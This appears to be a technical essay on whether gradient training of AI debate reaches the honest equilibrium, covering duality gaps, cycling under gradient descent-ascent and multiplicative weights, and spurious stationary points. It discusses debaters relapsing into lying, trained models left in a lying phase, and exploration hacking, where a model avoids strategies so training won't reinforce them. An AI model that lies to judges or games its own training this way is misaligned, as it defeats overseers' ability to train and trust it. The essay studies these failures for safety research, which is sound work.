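# Does debate training reach the honest equilibrium? Non-convergence of gradient-based learning in zero-sum games

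## The claim that debate training leads to honesty, and the terms needed to test it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, whose verdict sets each model's training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. For several years, work on debate consisted mostly of theorems and small experiments, but researchers now run it as reinforcement learning through self-play, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

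The safety argument for debate is about an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training adjusts two models in many small steps, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that those steps end at one.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses. Unlike people in competitive debates, who may be assigned a false position to defend, the debaters choose their own answers. After training, users need only the opening answer.

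The case for honesty as the best way to play this game starts from the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. They support it with examples like this one, in which the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge could never have counted the primes, yet Alice cannot win with a false total against a Bob who plays well, so her best opening is the true one. Under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the question's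 length) can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later weakened that assumption with protocols in which the honest debater has a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

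All of this is about which strategies win, and so is the one machine experiment in the 2018 paper. The judge was a classifier that recognised handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters saw the full image, committed to one true and one false label, and took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters chose each pixel by a tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge, not by a strategy they had learned. The result is decent evidence that honesty has the advantage when play is strong, at least in this toy game, but the experiment didn't test whether gradient training would find strong play.

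### Three claims that can fail separately

Getting from the debate game to a trustworthy model takes three claims:

1. At an equilibrium of the game, the debater who answers the question gives the correct answer. Call this an honest equilibrium.
2. Close to an equilibrium, that debater is still correct on nearly all questions.
3. Training brings the two debaters close to an equilibrium.

Whether training gets close enough to the honest equilibrium depends on how debaters behave near it. Suppose a debater could still gain one percentage point of win rate by changing strategy. If such a debater might lie on only one question in a hundred, rough convergence is enough. If it might lie on half of all questions, training has to reach the equilibrium almost exactly. Irving and colleagues hoped for the first case but admitted that the hope was "far from a solid argument".

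*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) divides the problem in nearly the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In this one, the developer has to defend two separate key claims, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium and that in any such equilibrium the system errs on at most a small fraction of questions. Two further key claims cover what happens after deployment. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can make the whole argument convincingly with current techniques.

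### What the 2018 paper conceded about convergence

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, some version of gradient descent could find approximate equilibria, for example through self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. They also hoped that training would be stable around those equilibria. In Section 5.6 of their paper, they wrote that existing self-play results gave them hope, but that they knew of no theory for why self-play should stably converge to optimal play. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that there is no guarantee of arriving at optimal play or at correct statements.

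The section then describes how training could go wrong. First, both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Then, while both are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies. Finally, one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

This cycle is plausible because debaters can forget how to expose lies. When both debaters are honest, there are no lies to expose, so the reward does nothing to preserve that skill and later updates can overwrite it. The liar presumably wins only "for a while" because its opponent relearns the refutations, after which the cycle can repeat. Honesty can be the best policy at equilibrium throughout, even though the debaters keep moving away from that equilibrium.

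As a remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest training each debater against a pool of opponents, made up of versions of its rival saved at different stages of the run. Some of these lie, so the debater keeps practising its refutations. The researchers say that this sometimes prevents bad cycles, but that it is not guaranteed to and is not always necessary. Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose first published version used an opponent pool and whose later versions did not. That is fair evidence that self-play can produce very strong play without special precautions. It is weaker evidence about equilibria, because an equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every possible opponent, including ones that never appeared in training, and beating the best human players doesn't require that. They end the section by noting that questions of stability and convergence are similar for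 debate and other competitive games, so debate can draw on future progress elsewhere.

Eight years later the gap is still there. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for analysing the game between the debaters while largely ignoring that debate is a training protocol. They point out that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. They model debaters who do not know the judge's standards in advance and must learn them from verdicts, and they construct cases in which adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers while cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes. These cases are little evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice, but they do show that we cannot infer in general that training will find honesty from the fact that honesty wins. The alignment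 team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, conceded much the same in a May 2025 post on its research agenda. Its guarantees are about equilibria, so it needs a reason to believe that a converged training run is at one. Learning theory supplies such a reason only when everything is convex, which roughly means that the loss surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys, and the loss surfaces of neural networks are not convex.

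### Equilibria, and how to measure the distance from one

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero, so one function $f(x,y)$ describes both. The first player's strategy is $x$, the second player's is $y$, and $f$ is the second player's payoff. The first player tries to minimize $f$ and the second tries to maximize it. In rock-paper-scissors, $f$ is 1 when the second player wins, −1 when the second player loses and 0 for a tie. A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always playing rock. A mixed strategy gives each move a probability, and $f$ is then the second player's expected payoff.

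A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy:

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\; f(x,y^*)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

No pair of pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors passes this test, since any player who is not winning would switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His minimax theorem states that

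$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y)=\max_y\min_x f(x,y).$$

On the left side, the first player must reveal its strategy before the second chooses, and on the right side the order is reversed. In rock-paper-scissors with only pure strategies, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, because whoever reveals a move first loses. With mixed strategies, both sides are 0, so revealing the probabilities first is no disadvantage.

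The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many strategies, even if the players mix. It is also hard to apply to debaters built from neural networks, because each player holds one set of weights at a time, and a single network of the same size may not be able to reproduce a mixture of two networks' behaviours. Buhl and colleagues therefore define their equilibrium over model weights, or policies, and list the existence of a suitable pair of models as a claim that needs its own proof. The 2018 paper refers to Nash equilibria rather than simply optimal play, partly because it also considers simultaneous statements and partly because debaters of limited capacity can behave as if information were hidden from them.

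In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, a follower sees it and plays a best response, and the leader chooses its commitment with that response in mind. In rock-paper-scissors, if the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not its actual move, the leader should play each move with probability 1/3. Every reply then gives the follower an expected payoff of zero, so "always rock" is a best response. But this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would gain by switching to paper.

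This difference matters for prover-estimator debate, a later protocol in which one model breaks its argument into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is for debaters trained "via standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria", so the theorem assumes that training converges. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), that protocol protects against dishonesty only in that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. An opponent that has not found the reply offers no protection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and says this should be much more stable to train for.

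The duality gap, or exploitability, measures how far a pair of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stood still:

$$\text{gap}(x,y)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the gap is 2. If the first player instead plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second plays each with equal probability, the second could gain 0.1 by always playing paper. The first could gain nothing by switching, so the gap is 0.1.

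This is quick to calculate for rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can compute it for language models because the formula requires the best of all possible opponents. Buhl and colleagues suggest approximating half of it by freezing one debater, continuing to train the other against it, and checking whether the frozen debater's reward falls. A large fall proves that the frozen debater was exploitable, but a small one is less informative because the extra training may have missed an exploit.

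### Why the existence of an equilibrium does not settle where training goes

The simplest model of two learners training against each other is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). At every step both players compute the slope of $f$ with respect to their own strategy and move a little way along it, the first player downhill and the second uphill:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t).$$

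The step size $\eta$ scales each update. For two debaters, $x$ and $y$ would be the weights of their networks, and $f$ would be the second debater's expected reward minus the first's.

In the uneven position above, the first player plays 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the second plays the even mix. All three moves do equally well against an even mix, so the first player's gradient is zero and it does not move. The second player's gradient favours paper over scissors, and with $\eta=1$ its mix becomes roughly 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23. The second player has now left its equilibrium strategy while the first is no closer to its own, so the duality gap has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 even though both players followed their gradients exactly. A smaller step makes the increase smaller but does not remove it.

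When a single model is trained on a fixed loss with small enough steps, each step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero, so the run cannot return to an earlier point. In a zero-sum game, one player's step lowers $f$ while the other's raises it, so $f$ no longer measures progress. The duality gap does, but neither player is trained to reduce it. A proof that an equilibrium exists shows that some pair of strategies satisfies the Nash inequalities. The path of training depends on the gradients at all other pairs, which the proof doesn't describe.

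Buhl and colleagues ask for separate evidence that a suitable pair of models exists, that training has converged, and that it has converged to an approximate global equilibrium. As evidence of convergence, they would accept diminishing returns from further training together with outputs that look roughly reasonable. This seems weak, because when one network plays both sides of a symmetric debate, its average win rate is one half throughout training, whatever it has learned. They offer what they call weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium, which is that an algorithm can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. A debate between language models is too large for that. Their hunch is that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, but the cycle in the 2018 paper can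 arise without this behaviour.

It also matters which strategies count as the result of training. The last iterate is the pair $(x_T,y_T)$ that the players hold when the run ends, and the average iterate is the average of all the strategies they played during the run. These can be far apart. For example, a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors has an average strategy very close to the even mix, but at every moment it holds a pure strategy that the right reply always beats.

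Many of the classical guarantees apply to the players' average play. A learning rule has no regret if, over a long run, it does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. When both players of a zero-sum game use such rules, their average play converges to an equilibrium. Lechner and colleagues point to two earlier papers, from 2024 and 2025, that obtain efficient no-regret rules for debate by treating it as a repeated game with a fixed table of payoffs. To use the average, though, a developer would have to store versions of the model from the whole run and draw one at random for each question. Averaging the networks' weights would not achieve the same thing, because the resulting network does not in general behave like the average of the originals. Developers usually keep the last iterate, so if the run stops while one debater is in its lying phase, they are left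 with a model that lies.

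## Why gradient learning circles or spirals away from an equilibrium

The inventors of debate worried that debaters might go back to lying because they had forgotten how to expose lies. Forgetting may make such cycles worse, but cycles can occur without it. Gradient descent-ascent can go in circles even in a game where each player controls one number, knows its slope exactly and has nothing to forget.

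### A game with one number per player

In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, the first player chooses a real number $x$ to minimize the product, and the second chooses a real number $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where neither player can gain by changing only its own number because the product stays zero. At any other point, at least one player's opponent has chosen a nonzero number, so that player can gain by raising or lowering its own.

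The slope of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the slope with respect to $y$ is $x$. If both players adjust continuously, which amounts to GDA with infinitely small steps, they follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium is $x^2+y^2$, and its rate of change is $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance. Each player responds correctly to the opponent's current number, but that number keeps changing. From $(1,0)$, the second player raises $y$ because $x$ is positive. A positive $y$ makes the first player lower $x$, and once $x$ is negative, the second player lowers $y$.

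Real training takes steps of finite size. If both players step at the same time, the new squared distance is

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. The distance grows because the gradients point along the tangent to the circle, and any straight step along a tangent lands outside it.

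Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. At $\eta=0.1$, a lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the equilibrium by 37%, while at $\eta=0.01$, a lap takes about 628 steps and increases it by 3%. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't reverse the spiral either, because every step still multiplies the squared distance by more than one. At best, the distance levels off if the steps shrink quickly enough.

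Gradient learning can also move away from equilibrium in larger games. Kadan and Fu (2020), in *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games*, consider games where each player's strategy is an unrestricted vector and the payoff is linear in each vector. They prove that under simultaneous steps the squared distance from the set of equilibria grows by a factor of at least $1+\eta^2\omega^2$ per step, where $\omega$ measures the weakest nonzero interaction between the players. In the game $xy$, $\omega=1$.

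### Taking turns

Suppose instead that the first player moves and the second player responds to the new value of $x$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}.$$

This small change stops the spiral. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found a quantity that alternating steps leave exactly unchanged. With equal step sizes in the game $xy$, it is

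$$x_t^2+y_t^2-\eta\,x_t y_t.$$

For $\eta<2$, the points where this takes a given value form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players never leave the ellipse they start on, so they neither converge to the equilibrium nor drift away from it. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026, however long they train.

The general theorem covers any payoff $x^\top M y$ where the vectors are unrestricted, the gradients are exact, and the step sizes are fixed with a geometric mean $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$ below $2/\lVert M\rVert$. Here $\lVert M\rVert$ is the most that $M$ can stretch a vector. Almost every starting point is then recurrent, meaning that play comes back arbitrarily close to it infinitely often.

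The proof uses a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890. Suppose we follow a small patch of starting points through training. Each player's half of an alternating update shifts the points sideways, which doesn't change the patch's area (or its volume, in more dimensions). The conserved quantity also keeps the patch inside a bounded region. That region doesn't have room for endless separate patches of the same area, so the patch must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions. Since the updates are reversible, we can run both positions backwards until the earlier one is the original patch. The overlap then shows that some points have returned to the patch where they began. Simultaneous steps in the game $xy$ expand the area by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ each time, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

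Bailey and colleagues point out that alternating updates are common when people train neural networks against each other, partly because this avoids keeping the old parameters in memory. That makes the result useful, but a run that stays bounded can look more successful than it is, since it may be no nearer the equilibrium after a million steps than at the start.

### The part of the gradient that rotates

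To see what makes $xy$ so badly behaved, it helps to look at how the players' gradients change as they move. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, do this by splitting a matrix of second derivatives into two pieces. For a two-player zero-sum game, write $w=(x,y)$ for both strategies together and $\xi(w)=(\nabla_x f,\,-\nabla_y f)$ for the direction opposite to the one in which the players move. The Jacobian of $\xi$, which the paper calls the Hessian of the game, is

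$$J=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{xx}f&0\\0&-\nabla^2_{yy}f\end{pmatrix}}_{S}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&\nabla^2_{xy}f\\-\nabla^2_{yx}f&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A}.$$

The symmetric part $S$ contains the curvature of the payoff in each player's own variables. The antisymmetric part $A$ contains the interaction, that is, how much one player's move changes the other's slope. If $e$ is the players' displacement from an equilibrium, a step of GDA near that equilibrium turns it into roughly $e-\eta Je$, and the squared distance becomes

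$$\lVert e\rVert^2-2\eta\,e^\top S e+\eta^2\lVert Je\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $A$ does not appear in the middle term because it is antisymmetric, so $e^\top A e = 0$. The interaction it describes moves the players around the equilibrium but not towards it. Only $S$ can pull them in, and it does so when each player's own payoff curves downwards as that player moves away from the equilibrium. The last term is the overshoot from taking a finite step, and it always pushes the players outwards. The game $xy$ has no such curvature, so $S=0$ and only the overshoot changes the players' distance from the equilibrium.

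Balduzzi and colleagues call a game a potential game if $A=0$ everywhere and a Hamiltonian game if $S=0$ everywhere. In a potential game, the players in effect descend a single function together. Hamiltonian games are named after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics. In continuous time, they conserve $\tfrac12\lVert\xi(w)\rVert^2$, which for $xy$ is half the squared distance from the equilibrium. Most games have both an $S$ and an $A$ component. A zero-sum game can have no rotation, as in $f=x^2+y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ don't interact.

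A little curvature can make the players converge instead of spiralling outwards. Adding $\tfrac{a}{2}x^2-\tfrac{a}{2}y^2$ to the game $xy$ gives each player a small penalty for large numbers. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2$. With $a=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, that factor is 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 times what it was, compared with 1.64 times without the penalty. With $a=0.01$ and the same step size, the players still spiral outwards, and they would need a step size below about 0.02 to converge.

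More generally, plain GDA converges for small enough $\eta$ if $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, and its gradients change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Strongly convex in $x$ means that $f$ curves upwards in $x$ at no less than some fixed rate $\alpha>0$, and strongly concave in $y$ means that it curves downwards in $y$ at no less than that rate. This curvature makes the inward pull at least $2\eta\alpha\lVert e\rVert^2$, and the limit on the gradients keeps the overshoot to at most a constant times $\eta^2\lVert e\rVert^2$. When $\eta$ is small enough, the pull exceeds the overshoot at every step, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

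Kadan and Fu prove a version of this for any number of players, assuming that an equilibrium exists and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. With two players and a step size of $\alpha/4\beta^2$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients change, their bound on the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a fraction $\alpha^2/8\beta^2$ each step. That fraction is 1/800 if $\beta$ is ten times $\alpha$, and 1/80,000 if $\beta$ is a hundred times $\alpha$. Plain GDA therefore converges in these games, but it may take a very long time when the interaction is strong and the curvature is weak.

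The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If only the first player has the penalty $\tfrac{a}{2}x^2$ in the game $xy$, with $a$ below 2, GDA still converges for any step size below $a$. This is because the rotation keeps turning the second player's error into error in the first player's position, which the penalty then reduces.

### Learning over probabilities

In a game with a table of payoffs, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player learns the probability of playing each move. The expected payoff $x^\top M y$ is linear in each player's probabilities, so $S=0$ here too. Unlike the variables in $xy$, probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one, so they stay bounded.

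Follow-the-regularized-leader is a standard family of learning rules for this setting. Each player scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then plays the mix of actions that maximises the expected score minus a penalty. This penalty, called a regularizer, discourages the player from putting all its weight on the leading action. An entropy-based penalty gives the multiplicative weights rule, in which each action's probability grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent that stays within the set of valid probabilities.

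Suppose two players use multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, in continuous time, and both start from the same mix, as they would if one model played both sides. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against the mix $(r,p,s)$ are $s-p$, $r-s$ and $p-r$. These add up to zero, and the average payoff of two players with the same mix is also zero, so the logarithms of the three probabilities have a constant sum and the product $r\,p\,s$ never changes. If the players start at $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, the product stays at 0.008. The even mix has a product of $1/27$, or about 0.037, so the players never reach it. They move from mostly rock to mostly paper, then to mostly scissors, and back again.

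Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this is typical. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The game has two players, finitely many actions and payoffs that add up to zero.
- It has an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use every action with positive probability.
- Both players use follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time and see the exact expected payoff of each action. Their regularizers must be continuous and strictly convex, with a smoothness condition, but can differ from one another.

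Almost every starting point is therefore recurrent, meaning that any exceptions together have zero volume.

The proof has the same two ingredients as the one for alternating steps. A player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the flow neither spreads nor squeezes a patch of scores, and its volume stays the same. There is also a conserved quantity that keeps play bounded. For multiplicative weights and an interior equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, it is

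$$G=-\sum_i x_i^*\ln x_i-\sum_j y_j^*\ln y_j,$$

which becomes infinite if any probability falls to zero. Its rate of change is $f(x^*,y)-f(x,y^*)$. Against a fully mixed equilibrium strategy, all of the opponent's actions do equally well, so both terms equal the value of the game and the difference is zero. Since $G$ stays finite, no probability can approach zero and no score can run infinitely far ahead of another. Poincaré's theorem does the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, the constant product $r\,p\,s$ is just $G$ in another form.

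If there is no interior equilibrium, $G$ falls until the players have almost stopped using the actions that no equilibrium uses, and then they cycle among the remaining actions. For this case, Mertikopoulos and colleagues need the slightly stronger assumption that the regularizers are strongly convex. When the only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, each player has one action left, so the strategies converge. This exception could matter a great deal for debate, since a debate game might have a pure honest equilibrium.

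### Fixed steps push play towards the boundary

With discrete steps, multiplicative weights spirals away from the equilibrium instead of circling it. Each step multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{payoff}}$, then divides by $Z$, the average of these exponentials under the current mix, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the three exponentials multiply to one, so each step divides the product $r\,p\,s$ by $Z^3$. Unless the mix is even, the payoffs differ, which makes $Z$ greater than $e^{\eta\cdot\text{average payoff}}=1$. Starting from $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the first step reduces the product by only 0.15%, but no later step raises it. The players spiral towards the boundary, where at least one action has probability zero.

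Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that multiplicative weights update never moves the players' strategies closer to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. They measure the distance between the equilibrium and the current strategies by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Standard analyses put an upper limit on how fast this divergence can grow, while Bailey and Piliouras prove a lower limit that is never negative. The result holds when the players use different or shrinking step sizes, and it extends to other follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms.

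*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) gives an independent proof that shows how the drift arises. With payoffs between −1 and 1, fixed steps of at most 1/4 and a fully mixed start that is not an equilibrium, a weighted version of $G$ rises at every step by an amount proportional to the variance of the (exponentiated) payoffs across each player's actions. This variance is zero for both players only at an equilibrium. If $G$ stayed below some limit, play would remain in a region away from both the boundary and the equilibria, where the variance has a positive minimum. But then $G$ would rise by at least a fixed amount at each step and eventually pass the limit, a contradiction. So $G$ grows without bound, and the smallest probability tends to zero.

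The boundary result can be weaker for other learning rules in the family. According to Cheung, if a rule allows probabilities to reach exactly zero, Bailey and Piliouras show only that play repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the boundary, not that it stays there.

An action that has almost vanished under multiplicative weights can still come back. Cheung proves that if the only equilibrium is fully mixed and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities keep falling below any threshold and then recovering above a fixed level. Recovery can be slow. If the opponent nearly always plays rock and $\eta=0.1$, the probability of paper grows by about 10% a step, so from one in a million it needs roughly 90 steps to reach 1% and another 40 or so to become the usual choice. During those first 90 steps the strategies barely change, and anyone monitoring the run could easily think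 it had converged. If a debate game had this structure, a long stretch of honest play would be poor evidence that lying would not return.

These results assume that players see exact expected payoffs, but debaters in training see the outcomes of particular debates. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when players update on sampled moves, their strategies still diverge from equilibrium and spend almost all of their time near pure strategies. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights doesn't stay within any reasonable range of the equilibrium, although ordinary rock-paper-scissors fails one of the theorem's assumptions. Discrete steps also make play chaotic. Tiny differences in starting point grow exponentially, so two runs that begin almost identically can stop at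 quite different points of the cycle.

### Why the average can converge when the players do not

In the continuous-time example, the players cycle from $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ while the product of their three probabilities stays at 0.008. The orbit treats the three moves alike, so each player's average mix over a full lap is exactly one third of each move. This average is the equilibrium, but the players' current mixes always stay some distance from it. Even at the best point in the lap, when the mix is about 0.33 rock, 0.63 paper and 0.04 scissors, either player could gain 0.29 a game by switching to the right move. At the worst point, either could gain 0.71. The duality gap therefore moves between about 0.59 and 1.43 and never approaches zero.

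The scores of rock, paper and scissors stay within a fixed distance of each other, which keeps the players circling and also makes their average strategies converge. Each score is the total payoff that a move would have earned so far. Dividing by the elapsed time gives the move's average payoff, so the gaps between the three averages shrink to zero. The moves are equally good on average only against an opponent whose average strategy is an even mix, so the opponent's average must approach that mix, even if the strategy itself never settles.

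A no-regret guarantee implies little about the final strategies. In continuous time, follow-the-regularized-leader has an average regret of at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic play can all have equally low regret.

With a fixed step size $\eta$, each step in the game $xy$ changes $x$ by $-\eta y$ and $y$ by $\eta x$, so the sum of all past strategies depends only on where the players started and where they are now. If the players alternate steps, they stay on an ellipse, so this sum stays bounded and the average strategy converges to the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. If they step simultaneously, their distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially, and eventually the average moves away too. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the average is 0.12 from the equilibrium after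 200 simultaneous steps but 1.44 from it after 1,000, which is more than the starting distance of 1.

Kadan and Fu simulated a three-player game with linear payoffs and $\eta=0.003$, and reported that the last iterate diverged while the average iterate converged. In that game too, the sum of past strategies is tied to the current ones, so the average must eventually diverge if the run continues with the same step size.

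Averaging is safer when players are choosing probabilities, because probabilities cannot grow without limit. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras prove that gradient descent with fixed steps has vanishing average regret in two-player games with two actions each, so average play approaches equilibrium even though current play does not. The usual analysis of multiplicative weights gives a weaker guarantee. Cheung explains that it guarantees an error that shrinks to zero if the players choose the step size to suit the length of the run, but with a fixed step it limits average regret only to an amount proportional to the step size.

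### When a network sets the probabilities

A neural network doesn't adjust its probabilities directly. It adjusts weights, and the probabilities come out of a nonlinear function of those weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study a simple model of this, which they call a hidden bilinear game. Each player has a vector of parameters, $\theta$ or $\phi$, a smooth function turns it into a strategy, and the players receive the payoff

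$$r(\theta,\phi)=F(\theta)^\top U\,G(\phi).$$

The underlying game is the table $U$, but the players follow gradients with respect to $\theta$ and $\phi$. Suppose each player has two strategies and the equilibrium of the underlying game is mixed. Continuous-time play is then typically periodic, provided the players start from parameters from which they could reach the equilibrium. In a hidden version of rock-paper-scissors, where sigmoid functions (smooth S-shaped curves) produce the probabilities, play is recurrent. With discrete steps, the quantity that continuous play conserves rises over time, much as the corresponding quantity does in the game $xy$.

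So the cycles don't depend on players setting their probabilities directly. The model is still far simpler than a debate between language models, because each player's parameters affect only its own strategy and the payoff is linear in each strategy. Even so, Flokas and colleagues find that from some starting points, the nonlinear functions cause the players to stop at parameters that don't correspond to any equilibrium of the underlying game.

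## How learning can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium

Gradient learning can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. The players stop wherever both slopes are zero, and at some of those points one player could gain by moving alone. Players can also be drawn into a cycle that they did not start on. This differs from the game $xy$, where they circle the equilibrium at the distance they started from. A spurious attractor is a point or cycle that attracts the learning dynamics but is not an equilibrium.

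### Local versions of an equilibrium

At a stationary point, $\nabla_x f$ and $\nabla_y f$ are both zero, so GDA does not move. Whether either player could gain from a small move depends on the second derivatives. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives tests for two kinds of local solution, assuming that $f$ is twice differentiable and the players' strategies are unrestricted.

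A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the Nash inequalities for all strategies within some small distance. It must be stationary, with $\nabla^2_{xx}f\succeq 0$ and $\nabla^2_{yy}f\preceq 0$, which means that $f$ never curves downwards in the minimizer's variables or upwards in the maximizer's. Conversely, a stationary point with

$$\nabla^2_{xx}f\succ 0\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla^2_{yy}f\prec 0$$

is certainly a local Nash equilibrium. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{xy}f$ plays no part in this test, because each player's move counts only while the other stands still.

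A local minimax point is the local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the minimizer as leader. The maximizer is at a local maximum, and the minimizer cannot lower $f$ by a small move once the maximizer has made its best small reply. Formally, there must be a function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to0$ as $\delta\to0$, such that for every small enough $\delta$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of the point,

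$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\;f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert y'-y^*\rVert\le h(\delta)}f(x,y').$$

The function $h$ allows the reply to be larger than the move that prompted it, as long as both shrink to zero together. To state the test, write $P$ for $\nabla^2_{xx}f$, $Q$ for $-\nabla^2_{yy}f$ and $R$ for $\nabla^2_{xy}f$. A stationary point passes if

$$Q\succ0\quad\text{and}\quad P+RQ^{-1}R^\top\succ0.$$

The second expression is the curvature the leader faces once the follower has replied. If the leader moves by $u$, the follower's best small reply is about $Q^{-1}R^\top u$, and substituting this into the second-order approximation of $f$ gives the second expression.

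Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference between a local minimax point and a local Nash equilibrium with $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$, where the minimizer chooses $x$ and the maximizer chooses $y$. With $y$ fixed at zero, the minimizer gains by leaving the origin, since $f(x,0)=-x^2$. But if the maximizer replies with $y=2.5x$, the payoff becomes $5.25x^2$, which is worse for the minimizer than the zero it would get at the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

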